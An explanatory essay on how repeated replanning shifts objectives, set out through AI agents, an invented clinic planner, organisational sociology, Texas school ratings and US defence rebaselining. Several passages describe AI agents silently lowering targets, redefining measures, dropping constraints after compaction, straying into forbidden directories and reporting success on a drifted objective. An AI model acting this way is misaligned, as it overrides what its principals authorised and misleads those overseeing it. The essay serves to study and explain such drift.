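# How repeated replanning can change the objectives a plan was meant to serve

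## What is a replanning loop, and when has its objective changed?

In a replanning loop, someone makes a plan, acts on it, looks at the results and revises the plan before acting again. Committees and companies have long worked this way, and AI agents do too. These agents are language models that use tools and take many steps on their own towards an assigned goal. Revising a plan ought to change only the means, but over many rounds it can also change what the work is for, even though nobody decided to change it and each revision looked reasonable. Sociologists use the term "goal displacement" for one form of this, in which an organisation replaces its stated goal with another, often a former means. AI researchers use the term "goal drift", which Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original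 objective over time.

### How the loop runs

Hospital teams use an especially orderly replanning loop. *Model for Improvement*, a guide from the Clinical Excellence Commission, a government health agency in New South Wales, describes its four steps. First, the team plans a small test and writes down what it expects to find. Second, it carries out the test, starting with perhaps one clinician on one day. Third, it compares the results with its expectations. Fourth, it decides what to change and when to repeat the cycle.

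The team asks three questions alongside this cycle: what it is trying to accomplish, how it will know that a change is an improvement, and which changes might bring about that improvement. The four steps address the third question. They sensibly don't include reconsidering the aim, but they don't include rereading it either. The team checks its results against what it expected, and those expectations can drift along with the results.

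For language models, the loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, which researchers had mostly studied separately. The model writes a short "thought", takes an action such as searching Wikipedia, reads the result and writes the next thought. A thought doesn't affect the outside world. It only adds to the text the model reads before its next step, so the plan and all its revisions are in the same record as the search results. *ReAct*'s example of a good revision is a cook who finds no salt and uses soy sauce and pepper instead, which changes the plan but not the dish the cook is making.

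Today's agents follow much the same pattern. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines them as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a user asks it to fix an error in a file. The program sends the request to the model, which returns a tool call to read the file. The program reads the file and sends back the contents, and the model returns a call to correct the error and then another to run the tests. The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call. A single user request can set off dozens of rounds, and a session can contain many requests.

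A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* likens to a working memory. When the record of a long job outgrows this window, the agent replaces the older part with a short summary and continues from there. This is called compaction, and the model usually writes the summary itself. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can request a summary when they want one or set a length that triggers it, and they can keep the latest turns word for word.

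The full record often remains in storage, but the agent no longer works from it because summarising it afresh would be too slow and expensive. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, summarising a history of 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the model Claude Fable 5 would cost about 13 dollars and take some 26 minutes for a single query. So the agent carries the old summary forward, and the next compaction summarises a text that already contains a summary. In the Codex session, the test results are long enough to force a compaction, and the user's original request may be lost in the process. Some agents also keep notes and to-do lists outside the window and read them back later.

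### What belongs to the objective

*Ends and Means in Planning* (Banfield, 1959) defines a plan as a decision about a course of action, which is a sequence of acts related to each other as means to an end. The end has an active side, the features of the future that the planner seeks, and a contextual side, the things the planner does not seek but cannot sacrifice without loss. Banfield's example of neglecting the contextual side is the man who burned down his house to get the rats out of the cellar.

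The active side is the goal, the result the plan is meant to bring about. The contextual side yields constraints once somebody states them. These are conditions on how to pursue the goal, such as an instruction to delete nothing without approval. The objective is the goal and constraints together, as the principal authorised them. The principal is the person or institution entitled to set and change the objective, such as a company's board or the user of an AI agent. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a task as a goal with a defined scope.

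A plan consists mostly of subgoals, intermediate results that matter only because they help to reach the goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), citing March and Simon (1958), describes an agent's work as a sequence of temporary subgoals. On this account, goal drift appears when one subgoal comes to dominate the task. For example, in a team of agents, the agent that checks answers may reject answers that already do what the user wanted, because it gives more weight to keeping out doubtful answers than to completing the task.

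A replanning loop is meant to revise the plan. It can drop a subgoal, replace it with another or discard the whole plan without changing the objective. If it alters the goal or a constraint, it has changed the objective.

The line between revising a plan and changing its objective is not always sharp. Siu and colleagues imagine a support agent that has to find out why a user cannot log in. Looking up flags on the user's account legitimately widens the work. But if the agent concludes that the password policy is to blame and starts rewriting the rules for other users in the organisation, Siu and colleagues class this as a new objective. The scope of the assignment was part of the original objective, and the agent has exceeded it, even if the rewrite is only an extreme way of trying to solve the login problem.

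### An AI planner in a clinic

In an invented example, a clinic asks an AI planner for 1,000 extra first appointments a month, without cutting follow-up visits. The planner draws up a plan, the staff carry it out, and the planner revises it at the end of each month based on the results. In the first month it sends text reminders so that fewer patients miss their appointments. The reminders make little difference, so it drops them and opens the clinic on Saturdays. It also sets a subgoal of processing referral letters within two days, then drops it when the letters turn out not to be the hold-up. None of these revisions changes the objective. After three months the clinic has about 700 extra first appointments a month. From this point, the objective can change in three ways.

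Replanning can lower the target. The planner notes that the clinic seems able to manage 700 appointments and writes the fourth plan around that number. This is a reasonable forecast, but once 700 replaces 1,000 as the target, the next monthly report shows the target as met and no longer shows the shortfall of 300.

The meaning of a measure can change while the number stays the same. Suppose nurses have begun to ring new patients before their first visit, and the planner starts to count the calls as appointments. The clinic can then reach 1,000 appointments with 700 visits and 300 calls, which is a different result from 1,000 visits. A call might be a good first appointment for some patients, but the clinic should decide whether it counts. Such questions can be settled beforehand. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Model for Improvement* gives an example about how fast patients move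 from the emergency department to a ward. The clock stops only when the patient physically arrives at a "real inpatient bed", and a "holding area" does not count.

The constraint can also disappear. The summary that the planner carries into the sixth month includes the target but omits the words about follow-up visits, so the planner gives 300 follow-up slots to new patients. The clinic gets the 1,000 first appointments it asked for, and a report that tracks only those appointments will show success. Improvement teams guard against this with balancing measures, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's term for measures that check whether a gain in one place causes trouble in another. For example, a hospital that shortens its patients' stays should also track readmissions. Arike and colleagues describe a similar loss in software, where an agent with permission to modify certain files keeps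 to them at first and then gradually strays into forbidden directories.

### Who decided, and who knew

Any of these changes could be proper. The clinic's managers might look at the figures and settle for 700. The cases differ in whether the principal decided on the change and whether anyone disclosed it, that is, reported it as a change of objective to the people who rely on the plan.

Objective drift occurs when the objective a loop actually serves changes without its principal deciding on the change. A change is silent if nobody disclosed it, regardless of who made it.

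| | Disclosed | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The principal decided** | The managers lower the target to 700 and announce it. | The managers lower the target to 700 and let the staff go on believing in 1,000. |
| **The principal did not decide (objective drift)** | The planner reports that it has lowered the target to 700, and no manager responds. | The planner writes 700 into the next plan as if it had always been the target. |

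The case in which no manager answered the report still counts as drift, because leaving a report unanswered is not a decision. People will dispute this because the managers could have objected. Siu and colleagues similarly require explicit approval from an authenticated source before an agent's governing objective may change.

The words "actually serves" matter too, because an agent can repeat its instructions correctly while working towards something else. Arike and colleagues judge agents by their behavior and make no claims about their inner states, partly because a model's own account of its goals may be unfaithful. In the clinic, one would check which target the planner uses to choose between two options, and which it uses to report success.

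A planner can keep missing its goal without drifting. If the clinic's planner reports 700 out of 1,000 month after month, it is failing, but the objective hasn't changed. A single bad step isn't necessarily drift either. Siu and colleagues imagine a shopping agent that has a weekly grocery budget and buys an expensive blender. If the agent is still shopping for groceries within the budget, the blender was one mistake, but if it has given up groceries for general shopping, its objective has changed. The purchase looks the same in both cases, so we have to look at the rest of the agent's conduct to tell them apart.

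A badly stated objective is flawed from the start. If the clinic had never mentioned follow-up visits, a planner that cut them in the first month would have followed its instructions. Arike and colleagues warn of a different problem, that even "initially well-specified goals may gradually shift". Some principals never state an objective clearly enough for anyone to depart from it. Banfield and a colleague studied the Chicago Housing Authority, which wanted to build as much housing as possible for people with low incomes and also to avoid furthering racial segregation. The two aims conflicted, and there was no way to tell which should take priority. If the authority had gradually given more weight to one, it would be hard to say whether its objective had changed.

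Military planners face the same difficulty with higher stakes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats a change of priorities after fresh intelligence as acceptable adaptation, and work towards an incorrect interpretation of intent as goal drift. It calls telling the two apart an open challenge. Asking who decided helps only in part. An agent has drifted if its reading of its orders slipped along the way, but not if it misread them on the first day and never changed course. Telling these cases apart requires a record of how the agent understood its orders at the start.

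The principal's objective can also change while the agent's stays the same. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) study users who alter a request partway through a conversation, and find that the withdrawn parts still influence the agent's answers and actions. They turned tasks with checkable answers into dialogues with planned changes of mind. Over 627 cases, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more superseded and withdrawn material. They call this intent drift, although the problem is that the agent has not fully adjusted to the user's change of mind. Such an agent may look faithful when judged by the first request, which no longer reflects what the user wants.

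## How do organisations come to pursue goals they were not set up for?

Sociologists broadly agree that organisations can end up pursuing something other than their stated goals, but they disagree about the cause. The classic explanations are officials' need for a salary, the training that makes officials reliable, the partners an agency has to win over, and the difficulty of measuring what it was set up to do. Only the measurement explanation has good quantitative evidence, mostly from schools in Texas. The others rest on case studies and argument.

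### Officials who live off the party

Robert Michels published the oldest of these explanations in 1911, after several years in minor posts in Germany's Social Democratic Party. The party was then the largest socialist party in the world and promised to make Germany democratic, yet a small group ran it, and Michels wanted to know why. In the chapters reprinted as *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966), he starts with the size of organisations. Ten thousand members cannot meet regularly or settle every dispute together, so they choose delegates. At first the members control these delegates closely. In the early Italian farm workers' movement, the head of a league needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected, and a negotiator could not open wage talks without written authority signed by every member.

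This stops being practical as the work becomes more complicated. Delegates have to know some law and speak well in public, so the organisation starts to train and pay them. From 1906 the German party had a school in Berlin for future officials. Of the 141 students Michels counts for 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 went back to manual labour. Ordinary members now see only summary reports of what their officials do. They also hesitate to dismiss leaders they don't know how to replace.

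According to Michels, money is part of the reason officials who have escaped control would use their freedom to change the goal. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, quote his remark that for leaders "loss of their positions would be a financial disaster". An official who has left the factory for a desk job in the party depends on the party's survival, so he becomes reluctant to do anything that might lead the state to break it up.

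Party officials could also put the organisation first in good faith. According to Michels, even radical socialists held that organisation was the only means to socialism, and that if democracy and organisation conflicted, it was better to give up democracy. Anyone who accepts this will see a threat to the party as a threat to socialism, so they will put protecting the party first every time and see each decision to do so as a step towards the original goal.

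Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, although their ideology required them to. In *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, Drochon reports that Michels attributed this to the parties' dependence on the national states in which they operated. The party, Michels wrote, was "no longer regarded as a means for the attainment of an end". Drochon adds that Michels believed the leaders meant well.

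Michels's evidence is too limited to justify calling the rule of the few an "iron law", as he did. Much of his first-hand experience came from Marburg, where the party branch was small and consisted mainly of artisans and independent craftsmen. Tolbert and Hiatt describe a well-known exception, the International Typographical Union, which Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied after the Second World War. Two factions competed for office in this printers' union, and leaders lost their posts fairly often. Members could force a referendum, and officials earned little more than the printers they represented.

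The small pay gap between union officials and working printers fits Michels's account well, since an official who loses little by going back to printing has less reason to hold on to his post. But nobody can say how much it mattered. The printers' odd working hours also led them to spend time together, and they often talked about union politics.

### Rules that become ends

Robert Merton describes officials who change their organisation's goal even though their jobs are secure. His 1940 essay on bureaucracy, included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957), begins with what a bureaucracy does well. It handles cases quickly and predictably, which requires officials to follow the rules whether or not they feel like it. The organisation therefore instils a stronger sense of duty than the work strictly needs. Merton compares the surplus to the extra strength an engineer builds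 into the supports of a bridge.

But this devotion moves from the organisation's aims to the details of its rules, so that, in the phrase Merton quotes, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". The official then applies a rule regardless of its purpose, even in situations that the people who wrote it never imagined. Devotion that generally helps the office run efficiently therefore makes it inefficient in particular cases. Merton thought that officials seldom fully realise this, because the rules have come to mean something to them in their own right.

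Promotion by seniority, rising pay and a pension also reward conformity, and an official who plans his life around them tends to become timid. But Merton warned against attributing all of this to self-interest. Officials also take pride in their craft and resent changes that others impose on it. He noted the same pride among pickpockets, who enjoy mastering the skill of stealing from the left front trouser pocket despite the risk.

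His main example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau decided that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his residence, although he had sailed under the American flag and lived at an American base. The bureau explained that counting the base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question.

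Merton's example is weaker than he suggests. The residence requirement was part of the law, so the bureau could reasonably treat it as a constraint. An official who waived it for a famous pilot would have been changing the objective on his own authority. To demonstrate goal displacement, Merton would have to show that the bureau was free to read the rule more generously and had forgotten the reason for doing so. His essay makes the mechanism plausible, but it contains no measurements, so it leaves open how common the problem is.

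### Partners who get a say

Michels and Merton both look for the cause inside the organisation. Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and supplied electricity in the American South, and found the cause partly outside the agency. His 1949 book, *TVA and the Grass Roots*, introduced sociologists to "cooptation", the practice of bringing outside groups into an organisation's leadership or decisions so that they will not oppose it.

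*Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) describes how the goals of the agency Selznick studied changed. The agency ran counter to the political culture of its time and faced pressure from organised local interests. It eased the pressure by giving those interests a share in its leadership, but they brought their own aims with them. The agency had to adapt its policies to keep their support, and over time these adaptations changed its purpose. Selznick thought the change was for the worse.

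Selznick also explained why such a change is hard to see from outside. An agency that shares real power does so informally, because yielding to a pressure group looks illegitimate. When it shares power formally, for example by giving a group seats on an advisory committee, it often hands over only the appearance of authority and some of the administrative work. Someone studying the agency's official structure might therefore find the groups with little influence and miss those with real power.

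But Hinings and colleagues point out that the Authority was also supposed to encourage local participation and decentralise decisions. When it gave way to powerful local groups, it was arguably serving one of its stated aims at the expense of others. It departed from its objective only if those groups were a poor substitute for the local public, or if participation was never meant to override the agency's other work. Selznick had good reasons to think something had gone wrong, but given the agency's aims, people could disagree about what.

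### Goals that nobody can count

In *Goal Displacement and the Intangibility of Organizational Goals* (1968), Warner and Havens argue that organisations drift from their goals because those goals are intangible, such as better character or a richer community life. For example, the staff of a youth club meant to build character cannot tell by the end of the year how much character they have built, but they still have to plan the next year and report to the club's funders. So they count members, meetings and money raised. If the plans and the budget then follow those numbers, the club will become good at recruiting members and holding meetings, and it may have no way to notice if these activities stop building character.

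This explanation requires only that officials use the information they have, whereas the others require them to be self-interested or unusually attached to their rules. One way to test it is to find an organisation under pressure to improve a number and check whether what the number is meant to measure improves too.

From 1993 Texas rated every public school as Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary, mainly by the share of pupils who passed state tests in reading, writing and maths. A school had to reach the standard with its white, Black, Hispanic and poor pupils separately as well as overall, a rule meant to stop schools from neglecting any group. Local newspapers printed the ratings, and a Low-Performing school might lose staff or close.

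For most of the 1990s, schools could leave pupils in special education and those who took the test in Spanish out of their pass rates. Pupils who were absent on the day or had recently moved to the district did not count either. There were fair reasons for these exemptions, since a school should not be penalised for taking in children who face particular difficulties. But they also let schools raise their pass rates without teaching pupils any more than before.

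Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal Displacement*, treated the excessive use of exemptions as organisational cheating, in which schools pursue a measured output at the expense of the outcome it stands for. They examined the difficulty of a district's task and its resources as possible causes. Such cheating is hard to study because a district with many disabled or newly arrived pupils ought to exempt more of them, so a high exemption rate is not evidence of cheating unless one knows what the legitimate rate would have been.

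*Tinkering Toward Accolades* (Cullen and Reback, 2006) got closer to an answer by following the same schools as their incentives changed. It models an administrator who can imperfectly predict which pupils will pass. The expected pass rate is the average of the pupils' individual chances, so exempting a weak pupil raises it. Suppose a school needs a pass rate of 70 per cent but expects 77 of its 114 pupils to pass, or 67.5 per cent. If it exempts four pupils who would have failed, 77 out of 110 pass, or exactly 70 per cent.

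If schools reasoned in this way, they would exempt more pupils from whichever group threatened the rating, and Cullen and Reback found that they did. In years when Hispanic or Black pupils did worse than their schoolmates, schools exempted up to 7 per cent more Hispanic pupils and up to 14 per cent more Black pupils than they otherwise would have. A rule meant to protect these groups had given schools a reason to exempt them. In a second test, Cullen and Reback used pupils' scores to work out what each school stood to gain from further exemptions. Strong incentives made a school 11 per cent more likely to increase the share of pupils it exempted from one year to the next, mainly through special education and absences.

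These are percentages of the exemption rate, not of all pupils. Cullen and Reback call the amount of strategic behaviour moderate, and such behaviour cannot account for much of the rise in Texas's scores. Between 1994 and 1998 the average pass rate in maths for Black pupils rose from 41 to 73 per cent. If schools had been exempting a fifth of these pupils, a 14 per cent increase in exemptions would have removed three or four in every hundred who took the test. Even if all of them would have failed, the pass rate would have risen only from 41 to about 42.5 per cent.

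### What happened to the pupils

A rising pass rate may overstate how much pupils have improved. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) note in *When Does Accountability Work?* that when schools are under pressure over a particular test, scores on it tend to rise, often dramatically, while scores on similar tests with nothing at stake rise slightly or not at all. The researchers therefore looked beyond tests, at whether the pupils went to college and what they earned at 25.

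The whole state adopted the ratings at once, so there were no unrated schools to compare against. Deming and colleagues instead relied on the standards rising over time. The pass rate required for an Acceptable rating rose by five percentage points a year, from 25 per cent in 1995 to 50 per cent in 2000, and the rate for Recognized rose from 70 to 80 per cent. A school could therefore be safe one year and on the edge of a different rating the next. Deming and colleagues compared pupils in the same school in safe years and in years on the edge, adjusting for earlier test scores and family background.

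The effects were concentrated among pupils who had failed a state exam in eighth grade, at about age 14, and depended on which rating was at stake.

| Effect on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of a Low-Performing rating | School within reach of a Recognized rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tenth-grade maths exam | +4.7 percentage points | −0.4 percentage points |
| Attending a four-year college | +1.9 percentage points | −1.8 percentage points |
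| Earning a bachelor's degree | +1.3 percentage points | −0.7 percentage points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Few of these pupils went to college, so a gain of 1.3 percentage points raised the share who earned a degree by about 30 per cent. Pupils in schools at risk of the lowest rating also took more maths, and once Deming and colleagues accounted for this, the effects on degrees and earnings almost disappeared. The pressure seems to have worked largely by getting pupils to learn more maths, which is what the state wanted.

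Schools within reach of a Recognized rating had an easier way to earn it, which was to move low-scoring pupils into special education, where their scores did not count towards the rating. These schools were 2.4 percentage points more likely to move such a pupil by tenth grade, which more than doubled the usual rate of about 2 per cent. The move also released pupils from the normal graduation requirements, and those who moved took easier courses and less maths.

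Deming and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each kind of school could rely on exempting pupils. Schools close to a Recognized rating averaged 114 pupils in the year group, few of whom were likely to fail, so a handful of exemptions could be enough. Schools at risk of a Low-Performing rating averaged 212 pupils, far more of whom were struggling. In 1996, when an Acceptable rating required a 30 per cent pass rate, a school of this size that expected 58 passes would have fallen short by about as much as the smaller school in the earlier example. But it would have had to exempt 19 pupils to reach the threshold, so teaching them was more realistic.

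Warner and Havens were right that a number can displace the goal it stands for, but it does not have to. The state used the same test in both kinds of school, and in one kind the pressure to raise the pass rate served pupils well. It mattered whether a school had an easier way to raise the rate than teaching. No one could tell from the ratings which way a school had chosen, because it could move up either by teaching its weak pupils or by reclassifying them.

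The Texas studies are much better evidence than Merton's anecdotes, but they address a narrower problem. They measure how schools respond to an incentive from one year to the next, so they offer little evidence about the slow change of purpose that Michels and Selznick described. Some administrators probably placed struggling children in special education knowing that they were doing it to improve the school's rating. Others may have believed the children belonged there, and found this easier to believe when the rating depended on it. The data cannot distinguish between the two groups. Either way, the schools were serving a different objective from the one the state had set, without the state's agreement.

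### Was there ever one goal?

All of this assumes that an organisation has a goal. Cyert and March (1963), in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, argued that organisations don't have goals, at least not in the sense that people do. In their account, a firm is a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things. Its apparent goal is the result of bargaining among its members, and may contain contradictions that they avoid by dealing with one demand at a time. Georgiou (1973), in *The Goal Paradigm and Notes Towards a Counter Paradigm*, wanted sociologists to stop explaining organisations by their goals and look instead at what each participant gets out of taking part.

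Tolbert and Hiatt describe organisations in this tradition as battlefields on which shifting factions compete for control. If this view is right, "goal displacement" is a misleading name for an ordinary event in which control has passed from one group to another. Tolbert and Hiatt suspect that most people who have worked in an organisation would recognise this picture. They also suspect that researchers still treat organisations as single actors partly because it is hard to derive predictions when everything keeps shifting.

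The objection weakens Michels's argument because he assumed that the workers wanted a revolution and that their leaders had abandoned it. Drochon reports later research which found that the rank and file wanted better living conditions, and the party increasingly worked for these. Max Weber, Michels's mentor, had warned him in a letter of December 1910 against assuming that leaders are always more conservative than their members. If Weber was right, the leaders may have been following the members, and the goal they gave up may have mattered more to Michels than to the members.

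Someone with the authority to set an organisation's purpose has usually written it down, for example in a law, a charter or a party programme. We can compare what the organisation does with that text even if its members never agreed on a purpose and joined for different reasons. The written purpose may explain very little of their behaviour, but it can still be the standard for judging it, just as a contract binds two parties who signed it with opposite hopes.

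On this view, the coalition theorists are mostly right about why organisations act as they do, but their objection does not refute the idea of objective drift. If the German party's programme called for revolution and no congress had voted to change it, a leadership that worked only for reform had departed from the authorised objective, however much the members liked the result. Their approval would be a good reason to change the programme, but until they did, the party would be pursuing an objective different from its official one. Georgiou could fairly answer that this makes drift a matter of paperwork. In a sense it does, but people outside the leadership often have little else to hold their leaders to.

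The reply works less well when the written purpose is itself a compromise. Legislators who cannot agree may pass a law that promises something to everyone, as perhaps happened with the Tennessee Valley Authority and its mixture of aims. There is then no standard for deciding which promise should have come first. The Chicago Housing Authority, with its two conflicting aims, was in the same position. In such cases one can still describe how the balance between the aims shifted and who gained from it.

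Research on "mission drift" often concerns charities and social enterprises (businesses with a social purpose), whose goals can conflict from the start. A standard example is the microlender, which makes very small loans to poor people and tries to cover its costs. A large loan costs little more to administer than a small one, so better-off borrowers, who can take larger loans, bring in more money for about the same work. A lender can move towards them through a series of sensible business decisions. Its charter authorises both the social purpose and the need to break even, so it helps only if it specifies how far one may be compromised for the other.

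A lender's average loan can rise because the lender is leaving the poor behind, or because poor borrowers do well, repay their first loans and come back for larger ones, which is what the lender was set up to achieve. Researchers often take a rise as a sign of the first, but telling the two apart requires knowing who the borrowers are and how poor they were when they took out their first loan.

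## How can small, reasonable revisions add up to a different objective?

Planners usually revise a target by adjusting the current one to reflect recent results, which is reasonable because results give some evidence of what is possible. But when each new target replaces the last, the adjustments accumulate. How far the target moves depends mainly on whether results rise and fall with it, which can't be determined from one month's figures.

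### A target that follows results

Cyert and March, who described the firm as a coalition, also proposed a rule for how its targets change. The new target is a weighted average of three numbers: the old target, the firm's own recent performance and the performance of comparable firms. If we leave out the other firms, the rule becomes:

new target = old target + a × (performance − old target)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1, the share of the gap that the planner closes at each revision. The target never moves if a is 0, and each new target equals the last result if a is 1.

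Suppose the AI planner in the clinic uses this rule with a = 0.5, so each new target is halfway between the old target and the actual result. The first target is 1,000 extra first appointments a month. The planner opens exactly that many slots, but one patient in ten doesn't turn up, so the clinic delivers 900 appointments. The planner lowers the target to 950 and opens 950 slots for the next month. Again a tenth of the patients don't turn up, so the clinic delivers 855 appointments, and the next target is about 903. Each revision cuts the target by 5 per cent, and after twelve revisions it is about 540.

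Now suppose every patient turns up, but the clinic has rooms for only 900 extra appointments, whatever the target. The first revision is the same as before, from 1,000 to 950. After that, the planner keeps halving the gap between the target and 900, so the target settles at 900.

| Revisions so far | Target if delivery is always 10% short | Change from original target | Target if delivery stays at 900 |
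|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | −5% | 950 |
| 2 | 903 | −9.8% | 925 |
| 3 | 857 | −14.3% | 913 |
| 6 | 735 | −26.5% | 902 |
| 12 | 540 | −46% | 900 |

The rule stops moving the target only when performance equals the target. If the rooms are the limit, this happens at 900. If a tenth of the patients always stay away, performance is nine-tenths of any target the planner sets, so the two can be equal only at zero. Each cut to the target also lowers the result that the planner will use to set the next one, so the target keeps falling toward zero.

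Real cases probably fall in between. If the clinic delivered 450 appointments regardless of its target, plus 45 for every 100 in the target, it would again deliver 900 in the first month, and the target would settle at about 818.

A more cautious planner lowers the target more slowly, but the target still approaches zero. With a = 0.1, it falls by 1 per cent at each revision and is 886 after twelve revisions. More frequent revision speeds up the decline. A planner that used a = 0.5 every week instead of every month would bring the target down to about 69 within a year. This is one reason the spacing of checks matters for AI agents that replan many times a day.

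The rule also raises the target after a good month. If the clinic alternated between 10 per cent over target and 10 per cent under, the target would fall by only about 1.5 per cent in a year. But if the planner cut the target after each bad month and left it alone after each good one, it would end the year at 735.

Someone reading the monthly reports might not notice a problem. The clinic whose patients miss appointments consistently delivers 90 per cent of its target, and the shortfall shrinks from 100 appointments to 54, but the number of appointments delivered falls from 900 to 486. The planner mistook the effect of patients not turning up for a limit on what the clinic could do. If it had opened about 1,111 slots, the clinic would have reached 1,000 appointments without changing the target.

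When people revise a goal, they don't always close the same share of the gap between the goal and their result. Theobald et al. (2025), in *How much do people revise their goals after successes and failures*, identify self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability, as a central link between missing or beating a goal and revising it. Someone who has come to doubt their ability may therefore revise a goal differently after the same shortfall.

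### When the stated goal stays the same

An organisation can start aiming lower without changing its official goal. *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations* (Barlas and Yasarcan, 2007) simulates an improvement programme, such as staff training, in which managers announce a goal and initially keep it fixed. Performance starts at 100 on a scale where the ideal is 1,000. Staff work to close the gap between their performance and an "implicit goal", the level they are really aiming for.

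At the start, the implicit goal equals the stated one. But the staff also judge what is normal by a running average of their past results, and the implicit goal gradually moves towards this average. As the implicit goal falls, they make less effort, performance stops improving, and the poor results reinforce their idea of what is normal. The implicit goal can drop below current performance for a while, because the average still includes the weak results from the beginning. The stated goal would be unchanged in every document, although nobody was working towards it any more.

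Barlas and Yasarcan then let the staff form their implicit goal by weighting the stated goal and past performance equally. The implicit goal still fell at first, but then it recovered all the way to the stated goal. It recovered because the average of past performance and a higher, fixed goal is always above past performance, so the staff always had something to work up to.

The same remedy helps the clinic where patients fail to turn up. If the planner moves each target halfway towards the average of the latest result and the original 1,000, rather than towards the latest result alone, the target settles at about 909. Even if the original counted for only a tenth of that average, the target would settle at about 526 instead of falling towards zero. The original target can therefore stop the decline without being binding, provided the planner keeps including it in the average.

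Barlas and Yasarcan thought a guaranteed recovery was too optimistic for the simulation, because people give up on goals they think they can't reach in time. They added a 200-day deadline and made the staff's effort and attachment to the stated goal depend on whether success still looked possible. With a stated goal of 600, the staff lost faith early, stagnated and eventually gave up. With a goal of 450, they recovered for a while but gave up as the deadline approached, and with a goal of 400, they succeeded.

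Managers therefore have a reason to lower a goal on purpose. Barlas and Yasarcan tested managers who reduced the stated goal when progress stalled and raised it again when progress picked up. When these managers started with a stated goal of 900 and had the same 200 days, performance reached about 500, better than with the fixed goal of 400. When they had 500 days, it reached 1,000. The ideal stayed at 1,000 throughout, so the lower goals worked as subgoals toward it.

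Barlas and Yasarcan chose settings that seemed reasonable to them rather than estimating them from a real organisation, so the difference between a goal of 400 and one of 450 has no practical meaning. The simulation does show that lowering a target after poor results can lead to either decline or recovery, depending on what happens to the target afterwards.

### Which plan to compare with

The clinic's managers might ask for a warning whenever the target changes by more than 10 per cent. They will never get one if they compare each plan with the previous one, because every change is 5 per cent. If they instead compare each plan with the original baseline, the first authorised statement of the objective, they will get a warning at the third revision, when the target is 857, just over 14 per cent below the baseline.

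The second comparison requires someone to keep the original. An AI planner that carries forward only its latest plan has no original to compare with, and it can lose a constraint in a similar way when it repeatedly summarises its own record. The comparison also fails if someone keeps replacing the baseline. If the planner declares a new baseline after every second revision, 903 becomes the baseline, and the next two targets, 857 and 815, are both within 10 per cent of it. Then 815 becomes the baseline, and so on. The managers would never get a warning, even though they had asked for a comparison with a baseline.

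A 10 per cent limit also allows smaller changes. In the clinic with too few rooms, the target settles at 900 without passing the limit. The managers may be content with 900, but they would have accepted a permanently lower target without discussing it.

### Weapons programmes that reset to zero

Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, a warning rule of this kind, the US Defense Department must report large cost increases in its major weapons programmes. The rule applies to unit cost, which is the cost of a programme divided by the number of aircraft, missiles or other units it buys. Before 2006, the department had to notify Congress when unit cost rose 15 per cent above the baseline, and to certify the programme to Congress at 25 per cent.

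This baseline was the latest one the department had approved, and the department could approve a new one, a step known as rebaselining. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, pointed out in *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) that a new baseline "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero". Of the 81 programmes on which the department reported in 2003, 49 had been rebaselined more than once. The F/A-22 fighter, which started in 1992, had been rebaselined 14 times.

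| Programme | Change in unit cost since latest baseline | Change in unit cost since original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| F/A-22 fighter | −0.3% over 4 months | +72% over 143 months |
| H-1 helicopter upgrades | −1% over 20 months | +102% over 87 months |
| V-22 aircraft | +6% over 20 months | +132% over 212 months |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | +4% over 34 months | +208% over 174 months |

These figures exclude inflation. The department gave Congress the first column in that form, but not the second. Its reports did include a longer cost history, but that history included inflation, so it could also mislead. It made the unit cost of another fighter, the F/A-18E/F, seem to have barely changed, although the cost had risen by more than a third in constant dollars.

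The department was following the law, and a senior official had to approve every new baseline, but nobody had to tell Congress promptly. The department approved a new baseline for the DD(X) destroyer on 23 April 2002, and Congress first saw it in a regular report in April 2003, after passing the next defence budget. If the department counts as the principal, it changed the objective properly but was slow to disclose the change. The change looks more like objective drift if Congress counts as the principal because it pays for the programmes.

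A rule that measures growth only from the latest baseline can miss any amount of growth. If a programme gets a new baseline each time its unit cost rises by 14 per cent, it never reaches the 15 per cent mark that triggers a report, but after four rounds its unit cost is 69 per cent above the first estimate. According to a Department of Defense glossary, Congress eventually changed the rule to stop programmes from avoiding reports by rebaselining shortly before they reached 15 per cent. GAO's figures are consistent with that tactic, but they can't show how many of the new baselines were set for this purpose.

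### Two baselines instead of one

In January 2006 Congress kept the existing cost growth thresholds and added a second pair that measures growth from the original baseline. The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions* (August 2025 edition) sets the thresholds as follows. Exceeding either figure in a given row counts as a breach.

| | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
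| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

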